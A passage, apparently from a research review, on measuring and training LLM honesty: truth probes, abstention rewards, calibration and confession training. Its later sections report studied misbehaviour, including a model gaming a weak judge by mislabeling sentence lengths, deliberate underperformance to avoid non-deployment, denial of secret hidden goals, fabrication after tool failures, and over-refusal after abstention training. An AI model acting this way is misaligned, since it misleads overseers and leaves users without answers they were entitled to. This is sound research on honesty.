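Probes trained on true and false statements did much worse when the model changed an answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a short biography of the user, who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. A probe trained on such cases scored above 0.95 at detecting the changed answers, but the true-or-false probes scored only 0.62. They scored 0.74 in the pretrained version of the model, so post-training seems to have moved the two signals further apart. The framing changes here as well as the task, because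 the question stays the same and only the user's biography is added.

A single probe trained on all the data, including the changed answers, worked well on everything. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of data fails to find them. But a probe can also succeed by adding up separate signals. Suppose right answers shift a model's activity in direction *u* for quiz questions and in an unrelated direction *v* for maths problems, so that *u*·*v* = 0. A probe with weights *w* = *u* + *v* responds to both:

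$$w\cdot u=|u|^2,\qquad w\cdot v=|v|^2$$

A probe that combines the separate directions for two tasks works on both, but it would be useless on a third task with its own direction. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks, as one would expect if each task had its own direction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of this kind.

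They also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They pushed the activity of Llama 3.1 8B along each direction and measured the ratio of the probability it gave the right answer to a factual question to the probability it gave a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of data raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7% (changes of 0.05 and −0.07 in its logarithm). These effects are tiny, but they suggest that a direction useful for detecting falsehoods may not be useful for preventing them.

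### The same facts, used differently

Different tasks usually involve different facts, which makes failed transfer between them hard to interpret. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) avoided this problem by building several tasks from the same facts about which country a city is in. Some statements needed one fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Others required counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

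In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on counting among two cities scored 0.57 on counting among five. A probe trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82, so the signal was present but the two-city probe did not pick it up. A probe trained on simple sums scored 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Transfer therefore depended more on the number of steps the task required than on its subject. The longer counting statements also contain more words, which might account for part of the drop.

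The truth direction also changed when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city, becoming almost unrelated to the direction for the bare statement. Different wordings of the instruction produced very similar directions, so the main difference was between reading a statement and judging it. The researchers ran their probes on statements they supplied, and a model writing its own biography might behave differently again.

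### Where fabrication shows in the network

If errors are detectable at different layers in different tasks, a probe fixed to one layer will work better for some tasks than others. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) gave small models a source document and a text that another model had written about it. They measured each layer's attention to the source and found the layer where this measure best separated faithful text from fabrication. The table shows how far through the network that layer was.

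| Task | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 71% | 79% | 86% | 81% | 67% |
| Claim checking | 83% | 57% | 50% | 56% | 43% |
| Summarization | 67% | 64% | 32% | 16% | 45% |
| Data-to-text | 71% | 43% | 21% | 12% | 40% |

Question answering peaked late in every model. Singh and colleagues suggest that checking a claim only requires comparing it with the source, while answering a question also requires resolving conflicts between the source and remembered facts, which takes longer. They write that claim checking always peaks earlier than question answering, but in the smallest Qwen model it peaks later.

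I would be wrong to treat these percentages as fixed properties of the tasks.

Even within the Llama family, the best layer for summaries is 64% of the way through one model and 16% of the way through the other, a gap as wide as most of those between tasks. The study also draws on HaluEval, where Chundru and Biswas could spot nearly all the planted errors in question answering without seeing the source, so the late peak may partly reflect odd names in the answers. And because these models were reading other models' text, the results on where they detect mismatches don't show where a model detects its own ignorance as it writes.

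*Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses models as readers, and it shows that one probe can work for several tasks when a source is present. Across four reading models, the probe scored 0.86–0.88 for data-to-text writing, 0.86–0.87 for question answering and 0.77–0.84 for summarization. The models' internal activity also held information that was missing from their answers. The probe scored 0.88–0.89 overall, while the same models scored only 0.42–0.73 when asked whether a response contained anything unsupported.

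Even a signal shared across tasks may need a different cut-off for each one. Suppose a probe flags 80% of fabricated responses and 15% of sound ones. About 74% of its flags are correct in a task where 35% of responses are fabricated, but only about 37% are correct in a task where 10% are fabricated. A model that declined to answer whenever this signal appeared would be right most of the time in the first task and too cautious in the second.

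Even a perfect detector of missing knowledge would miss most errors in summaries, because they are misreadings of the source. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that a method for detecting hallucinated translations from attention patterns carried over only partly to summaries. The paper attributes this to the difference between failing to retrieve content from the source and misusing retrieved content.

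### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

*HACK* separates fabrication caused by ignorance from fabrication despite knowledge. The researchers asked three pretrained models questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets. Each model answered every question six times, after seeing three example questions. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between.

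The researchers then asked the known questions again, with different text before each question. Some prompts told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user or another persona, and some were ordinary requests for help. One prompt described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test, and included deliberate typos. The table shows how often the models got a known fact wrong with these prompts.

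| Model and questions | Known facts | Ordinary request | Told to be truthful | Persona | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 67% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 65% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 35% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
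| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 31% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

Even asking a model for accuracy could lead to an error. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and accurate.

Some of these errors may be due to having fewer examples rather than to the new wording, because the altered prompts contained one example question instead of three. This doesn't affect the differences between the four kinds of prompt, which are small, between 0.5 and 3.4 points in each row. The wording changed which questions a model got wrong more than how many. Of the questions that a model got wrong under either of two kinds of prompt, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both.

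To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity away from the average for wrong answers and towards the average for right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown facts. The gap supports the distinction between known and unknown facts, although most errors in both groups remained. The models may also have known some of the "unknown" facts, since a model that fails six times with one prompt might succeed with a paraphrase.

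The signal of error was much the same under all four kinds of prompt. A probe trained on errors from the other prompts scored within five points of one trained on the prompt being tested. For short factual questions, then, one signal can indicate errors across many wordings, even though the model gets different facts wrong depending on the wording.

Confidence was a less reliable guide. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, seems to make this worse. About a fifth of the pretrained Mistral model's hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. A model that learned to decline only when its confidence was low would still make these high-certainty errors.

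### Does framing change what a model knows or what it uses?

A prompt can make a fact that a model learned in training easier or harder to produce, but it can't remove the fact, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. *HACK* shows this effect, but also shows that it accounts for a small share of wrong answers to short questions. On Natural Questions, Llama didn't know 64% of the answers and knew 31%. With the Alice and Bob prompt, it gave wrong answers to 13.9% of the questions in that 31%. These errors made up about 4% of all questions, so ignorance affected about 15 times as many.

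Bigger changes to a request have bigger effects. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that in about a quarter of cases, asking for five facts at once instead of one changed whether small models got a fact right. The models also used partly different components to produce the two answers. Long answers may therefore leave more knowledge unused than short ones, and a probe trained on short answers might not detect that knowledge.

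Some models in *Refusing the Impossible* voiced doubt about a package and then used it anyway. They needed training in how to act on that doubt, and a better internal signal would not have helped them.

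## Does learning to admit ignorance in one task carry over to others?

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure by changing the reward for that answer. A model trained this way on history questions may then admit ignorance on medical ones, which is transfer across subjects. It may also stop inventing details in biographies, which is transfer across task types. Honesty training needs both because developers can't train a model on every kind of request, but most experiments have tested only transfer across subjects.

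### A penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, proposed a method called Reinforced Hesitation. Where ordinary reinforcement learning gives nothing for either an error or an abstention, they made errors cost more:

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{right answer}\\ 0 & \text{"I don't know"}\\ -\lambda & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a model does best if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is the same threshold that Kalai and colleagues use, written differently.

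The researchers also tested whether telling a model the penalty would be enough. They gave 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from school maths, medical exams and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed the models to decline and set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At 100 points, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. The size of the penalty made almost no difference.

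Kalai and colleagues had more success with stated penalties on SimpleQA. They used different models, but the difference in task may also have mattered, because a model may detect that it can't recall a fact more easily than it detects an error in its reasoning.

Training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, on puzzles about islanders who always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With a penalty of 1, it got less than 2% wrong and declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only about 10% of the easy ones. On competition maths, a larger model's share of wrong answers fell from 11.4% with no penalty to 2.75% with a penalty of 10.

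In the medical experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on MedMCQA and tested it on MedQA, a different set of questions. MedQA questions describe patients at length and have a median of 114 words, compared with about ten for MedMCQA.

| Penalty in training | MedMCQA: answered | MedMCQA: right, of those answered | MedQA: answered | MedQA: right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
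| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 54% | 59.3% | 76% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 21% | 75.5% | 26% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 7% | 87.0% | 6% | 85.7% |

The caution carried over to the new questions, though less fully for the model trained with the lowest penalty, 1. That model answered many more of the patient descriptions than of the short questions, although it was hardly better at the descriptions. The two sets of questions were very different, but in both the model chose one letter from a list of options that included "I don't know".

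### The same reward in new subjects

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same reward with λ set to 1. They trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on three others. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the model declined when it didn't give the right answer.

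| Questions | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Declined, of those it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (trained) | 40% → 39% | 45% → 16% | 26% → 73% |
| Natural Questions | 44% → 44% | 49% → 31% | 12% → 45% |
| HotpotQA | 34% → 33% | 54% → 19% | 18% → 72% |
| MuSiQue | 11% → 8% | 65% → 16% | 28% → 83% |

On all three collections of questions it wasn't trained on, the model replaced many wrong answers with admissions of ignorance and lost few right ones. This is good evidence of transfer between sets of factual questions.

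The evidence for transfer to maths is weaker. Wei and colleagues also tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and describe the result as strong generalization. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, but nearly half of that drop came from solving more problems rather than declining more. The model declined only 2.7% of all the problems. Of those it didn't solve, it declined about 18%, up from 4%.

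Even on factual questions, the training may not teach a model much about what it doesn't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared TruthRL with a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged and withholds the answers with the lowest confidence. If both methods answer the same share *c* of questions, the error rate among the answers is:

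$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate. *G*<sub>ans</sub> is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets half its answers wrong and then declines 30% of the questions. If it declines at random, *G*<sub>dis</sub> is 0.5 and the error rate stays at 50%. If it would have got 84% of the declined questions wrong, the error rate falls to about 35%.

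Across nine combinations of models and datasets, *G*<sub>dis</sub> averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the unchanged models, whose confidence Zhang and colleagues measured by sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning. TruthRL made fewer errors only because its training had also improved the answers. The unchanged models' sampled answers already indicated which questions they were likely to get wrong, and training mainly taught the models to admit ignorance on those questions.

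### Stating a confidence

Another approach is to let the model answer every question but make it say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$r=z-(q-z)^2$$

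The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is highest when the model states *q* = *p*, and it then equals:

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

A model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating how likely it is to be right. The first term of the reward is essential because, with the Brier term alone, the expected reward would be −*p*(1 − *p*), and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), training on the Brier score alone reduced a model's accuracy to zero.

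Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: right | Six other sets: calibration error |
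|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only right answers made the model's confidence less reliable on the untrained sets. RLCR halved the calibration error on those sets, but the error was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well on the untrained sets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69). In a new subject, answers given with 80% confidence may therefore be right at a different rate, but they are still more likely to be right than answers given with 40%.

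*You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports a similar gap between ranking questions by answerability and deciding which ones to answer. A classifier trained on one reasoning dataset to decide when to abstain still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well on another, with an AUROC of 0.93. But its decisions on the second dataset were no better than those of the original model with a suitable prompt, partly because the rule for turning the score into a decision didn't carry over.

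All of these tests use questions with one answer. They show that learning to admit ignorance carries over from one subject to another, but not whether it carries over to tasks in which a model makes many claims at once.

### When the request is a biography

Suppose a model trained on short questions has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. A user then asks it for a biography of Kalai. The model's uncertainty about the title now arises only in the middle of a sentence about his education, at a point where a title would fit.

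The training rewarded the model for declining a whole request with a fixed phrase when it doubted the answer. It never rewarded the model for leaving out one doubtful detail, such as the title, while keeping those it knew, such as Carnegie Mellon. If the model applies this lesson literally, it will either refuse to write the biography, which is too cautious, or write it in full, because most of the content is familiar.

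The cue that leads a model to decline in one task may also be missing in another. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 refusals to solve logic puzzles and found that 59% gave effort as the reason, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". A model's stated reason may not be the real one, but a model that has learned to give up after a long struggle would not have that cue while writing a fluent biography.

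Other rewards score long answers directly, and they encourage different behavior. Suppose the model could include 20 details, and is 95% sure of 14 of them and 20% sure of the other six. Suppose also that errors are independent. One reward adds 0.4 points for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for each false one. Another gives one point if the whole answer has no errors.

| Biography | True details | False details | Reward per claim, total | Reward for the whole answer |
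|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 details | 14.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.00003 |
| The 14 likely details | 13.3 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| One likely detail | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| No details | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding each claim separately favours the biography that most readers would want, which leaves out only the doubtful details. Rewarding the answer as a whole favours leaving out everything else as well, unless something else in the training prevents this.

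### Evidence from long answers

Bang and colleagues' results for two Llama models already hinted that a habit of declining short questions doesn't help much in long answers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this directly in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small models on short questions, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. When later asked for biographies from the FactScore benchmark, Qwen3 4B declined about 30% of the time and MiMo 7B about 20%. The researchers conclude that caution learned on short questions carried over to long answers.

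Their experiment can't show whether learning to admit ignorance on short questions carries over to long answers, because they also trained the models on long answers. A long answer earned most of its reward only if a judge found every claim in it supported, so this training directly favored shorter answers. To test for carryover, the researchers would have to train one copy of a model on short questions alone and check each claim in the biographies it writes.

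Wang and colleagues also found that refusals can depend on a single sentence in the prompt. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. People who ask for a biography rarely add such an instruction, so a model could do well on an abstention test and never decline to answer in ordinary use.

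Training on a wider range of requests seems to work better. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on prompts from real chatbot conversations. The reward was 1 if a judge model found no contradiction between the whole response and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also gets a reward of 1.

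The model improved at both biographies and short questions. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the details it learned to leave out were mostly false. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and the model declined 55% of the questions. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

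This is the best evidence that one kind of training can reduce fabrication in several task types. The real conversations already included many kinds of request, so it doesn't show that training on short questions alone is enough. The short-question tests also included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

The same experiments show that a reward can help in one task and harm another. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the model using a judge that rated the overall quality of responses. This copy gave slightly fewer wrong answers to short questions, but the share of false claims in its biographies rose from 76% to 80%. A smaller Qwen model changed in the same directions. These changes are small, but they fit the idea that judges reward detail in long answers even when some of it is false.

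### Rewarding each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a reward per claim like the one in the example. Their model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, first breaks its planned answer into claims and gives each one a confidence, such as 0.3 for a date it can't confirm. If $z_k$ is 1 when claim *k* is true and 0 when it is false, the reward for an answer with *N* claims is:

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-0.6)$$

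A claim with probability *p* of being true adds *p* − 0.6 on average, so the model gains only by including claims that are more than 60% likely to be true. Without the 0.6 deduction, the model would do best by writing as many claims as possible. An answer that is irrelevant or breaks the required format earns −1, which discourages the model from avoiding errors by changing the subject.

When a model gives a confidence for each claim in a biography, readers can see which claims to doubt. If the model is sure of the university but unsure of the dissertation title, readers can't tell that from an overall confidence of 70%. A developer can also use the separate confidences to remove claims below a chosen threshold before the model writes the final text.

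The share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% in biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact's better-documented subjects. Most of the improvement in biographies came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to prefer versions of its answers with corrected confidences. The reward per claim then added about one percentage point.

The model didn't get better at telling its true biographical claims from its false ones. Its AUROC on biographies was 0.69 before training and 0.68 after, and its calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. On LongFact, however, its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. So even training that targets individual claims can teach a model to make fewer false ones without improving its ability to tell which of its remaining claims are true.

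### Forms, searches and tools

Training a model to decline quiz questions it can't answer probably won't improve its summaries much, because a model that misreads its source is usually not uncertain about what the source says. Wang and colleagues raised the share of fully supported answers about long documents from 47% to 82% in one model, but they trained it on that kind of task, and its answers contained about half as many claims as before.

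The format of an answer can override a habit of abstaining. *PhantomFill* (2026) reports that fabrication rose from 2% to 100% when models had to fill in a form field instead of replying in free text. A model can say in free text that the information is missing, but it can't do so in a form that requires a value, or when it is told to list references and nothing else.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that a model's willingness to admit ignorance can depend heavily on the setting, even when the question stays the same. The researchers asked 27 models 300 questions about features added to the game Minecraft after a cutoff date. The models answered either from memory or with five passages from older documentation that didn't contain the answer. Cohere's Command A admitted that it lacked the answer 2% of the time from memory and 70% of the time with the passages. Its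 learned ability to notice gaps in documents had not carried over to gaps in its memory.

Letting models request up to two more rounds of passages undid part of this benefit, lowering the average rate of correct abstention by 10 percentage points. Some models also denied a question's premise instead of admitting they didn't know the answer. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item wasn't "recognized" in the game and would therefore give none. The armor does exist, but it was added after the cutoff date. A model that has learned to reject false assumptions may make this kind of error, which a reader could easily mistake for caution.

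An agent can object to a task after carrying it out, so *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents, distinguishes between saying no and withholding the action. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) keeps a harmless prompt fixed and varies only whether a tool returns anything usable. When the tools failed, agents stated values that the tools had never returned.

The closest training experiment on agents concerns harmful requests rather than ignorance. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in writing, then tested whether they also stopped calling a tool to fulfill them. Three models did, while still making at least 95% of harmless calls. The training didn't transfer cleanly to tool use in every other model, and each model had only one training run. If learning to refuse in writing doesn't reliably change tool use even for harmful requests, developers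 shouldn't assume that learning to write "I don't know" will change it.

### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback is that the model may refuse questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to imitate example answers that say "I don't know" to questions it previously failed. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning model declined 91% of the GSM8K maths problems and solved only 2%, while the model without this training solved 83%. The habit of declining had carried over to maths without the ability to judge when to decline.

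Penalties can have the same effect. In the competition maths experiment, a penalty of 1 removed 5.2 wrong answers and 0.9 right ones per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 removed 8.7 wrong answers and 25.6 right ones. The model trained without a penalty solved 75% of the problems that the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined. In the medical experiment, a penalty of 10 made the model decline more than 99% of the questions, and a penalty of 20 made the puzzle model decline every question.

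The training algorithm is part of the reason. Many of these methods sample several responses to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, the samples may be a mix of wrong answers and refusals, with no correct answers, so the refusals always score above average. *KARL* (2026) finds that such groups have the most influence on how a model learns to abstain. Once the model refuses every time, all the responses score the same and the model stops learning from that question.

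*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in agents that search for information. The researchers first estimate the probability *p* that the agent will answer a question correctly, then give 1 − *p* points for a refusal. Answering earns *p* points on average, so it earns more than refusing whenever *p* is above one half. They also penalize the agent if it refuses more of a batch of questions than these estimates predict.

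In long answers, the drawback is usually lost detail. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 16.6 to between 5.2 and 8.0, depending on the version. Judging by the published accuracies, the number of correct claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 in one version but fell to 2.7 in the other. When the researchers rewarded the model for making more claims, it wrote more but became less accurate.

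Answers can also become vaguer. Chen and colleagues tested a reward based on the share of supported claims, and the model learned to earn it by making trivially true general statements or true but irrelevant ones. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the quality of responses, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the reward for the whole answer, the score stayed at 53.9, but only because the training also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. When the researchers weakened that penalty, the model produced short, uninformative answers, as expected from how the reward is calculated.

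A trained model's level of caution is also hard to adjust afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with a range of penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. Changing the stated penalty moved the model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points between models trained separately with different penalties. Zhang and colleagues instead train the model only to be accurate, then withhold answers that fall below a confidence threshold, which a developer can change without retraining the model. At the same answer rate, this method produced fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons on short factual questions.

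## Can honest reporting be trained separately from the task?

Training a model to be cautious often makes its answers shorter or vaguer. Another approach leaves the answer alone and trains the model to report afterwards what it made up or got wrong. Asked for a biography of Adam Kalai, the model might still write a fluent one with an invented dissertation title. But if then asked whether anything in the biography lacked support, it would say that the title did. Developers could ask the same question after a biography, a summary or a coding session, so they might not have to fix each task separately.

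### A report rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to write such reports, which it calls confessions. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions and goals the answer should have met, analyze whether the answer met each one, and list uncertainties and judgement calls.

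A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained confessions 25% of the time, on different examples from ordinary task training.

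The reward model has no information about whether the answer broke any rules, so it might reward a false confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly is usually easier than getting a false confession accepted. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so it does best to cheat. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of being accepted, the model still does best to confess honestly as long as the reward model accepts honest confessions more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

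OpenAI tried this by using the same weak judge to score a model's answers and its confessions, in which it reported its own violations. The task was to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge caught fewer violations as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

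The argument applies better to some fabrications than to others. If a model reports a test that it never ran, it can point to the missing run when it confesses. But if it invents a dissertation title, the conversation contains no evidence of whether the title is correct, and a judge without a reference can confirm only that the model had no source. A confession that the title is unverified would be accurate even if the title happened to be correct.

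### How often the model confessed to fabrication

Across OpenAI's tests, which were designed to induce misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all responses, so a model that rarely misbehaved but never confessed could get the same figure. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a breakdown for the five hallucination tests.

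| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Response contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Response contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't account for the rest. They imply that the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations (39.2/42.1) and also confessed after 21% of the responses that contained none (11.0/53.2).

A confession was therefore more than four times as likely after a hallucination as after a sound response, so it is evidence of a hallucination. But these tests made the model hallucinate in nearly half of its responses. If only 5% of responses in ordinary use contained a hallucination and the confession rates stayed the same, then out of 100 responses the model would correctly confess to about 5 and falsely confess to about 20, so only one confession in five would be right.

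The model's confession rate also varied across the 12 tests, which covered other misbehaviour as well as hallucination. It confessed to at least half of its failures in all but one test. The combined figures for hallucination don't show whether confessions work as well for biographies as for short questions.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, because it already tended to say it hadn't or not to mention the behaviour.

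One test seemed to show a decline. The model was told it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted the answers were wrong but didn't give the reason.

The tests pressure the model to misbehave in its answer, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more thorough and definite reports rather than greater honesty.

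### From quiz errors to hidden goals

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested honest reporting under direct pressure to lie. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on two short conversations for each of 385 school-level questions. In one, the model answers correctly and, when asked whether its answer was true, says yes. In the other, it gives a false answer and, when asked the same question, says no. The training taught the model both to give the false answers and to admit them.

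They then gave the model tasks that lasted 20 to 150 turns, along with a goal it was told to keep secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors, but only with American Airlines, even though other airlines were much cheaper.

When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden goal, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98, and when it had no hidden goal, it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Under longer questioning, the retrained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

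This is a much larger jump between tasks than most abstention experiments have tested. But the model carried over a willingness to disclose something already in its prompt, and the quiz errors were easy to recognize. Neither the training nor the test required the model to notice that it lacked a fact.

Li and colleagues investigated why the training worked. When they trained the model only to admit false answers, without also training it to give them, it no longer revealed any details of its hidden goals. The original model was already 99% accurate at judging whether such answers were true, so it had little to learn from the admissions. Training it to give false answers without admitting them lowered its accuracy to 72%. Honesty training seems to generalize when it corrects a model that would otherwise have been dishonest.

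Another experiment used questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same answer. When the model learned to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true, most of the transfer disappeared. When it learned to do the opposite, in line with its apparent beliefs, much of the transfer returned, even though its admissions were now factually wrong. Teaching a model to admit errors it doesn't recognize may therefore do little for its honesty in other tasks.

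As a side effect, the training reduced how often the model followed the system's instruction when a user's instruction conflicted with it, from 72% to 61% of the time. Some of its confessions may therefore reflect disobedience to the order to keep a secret, although Li and colleagues doubt this was the main cause. They also caution that a goal acquired in training might be harder to reveal than one stated in a prompt.

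Questioning also worked better when it started with a multiple-choice question. Asking openly about the secret objective led to more denials and refusals.

### General honesty training and its controls

Developers can also fine-tune a model on honest answers to many kinds of question, hoping to make it more honest overall. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models, whose training discourages them from discussing subjects that are politically sensitive in China. For example, the models often make false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some knowledge of the events.

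The training examples were unrelated to the censored subjects. In the most effective set, a model gives an honest or deceptive answer, then responds truthfully when asked whether that answer was honest. After this training, the smaller model produced 73% of the reference facts over ten attempts at each question, up from 26%.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses. This also made their answers more truthful, though less so than the honesty data did. When DeepSeek, a model with similar censorship, wrote new responses to the Alpaca instructions, the benefit disappeared. The improvement from Alpaca therefore seems to depend on who wrote the responses, not just on more training. So a rise in truthfulness after honesty training isn't always due to the lessons about honesty.

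*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes general honesty training as a baseline. Its five tests measure whether Qwen3.6 27B's reports reveal misbehaviour such as cheating on coding tasks or changing an answer to please the user. Asking the model about its behaviour gave an average AUROC of 0.776. After honesty training, the average ranged from 0.798 to 0.864 across nine training settings. No baseline was fine-tuned on ordinary chat data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of honesty data from that of further training.

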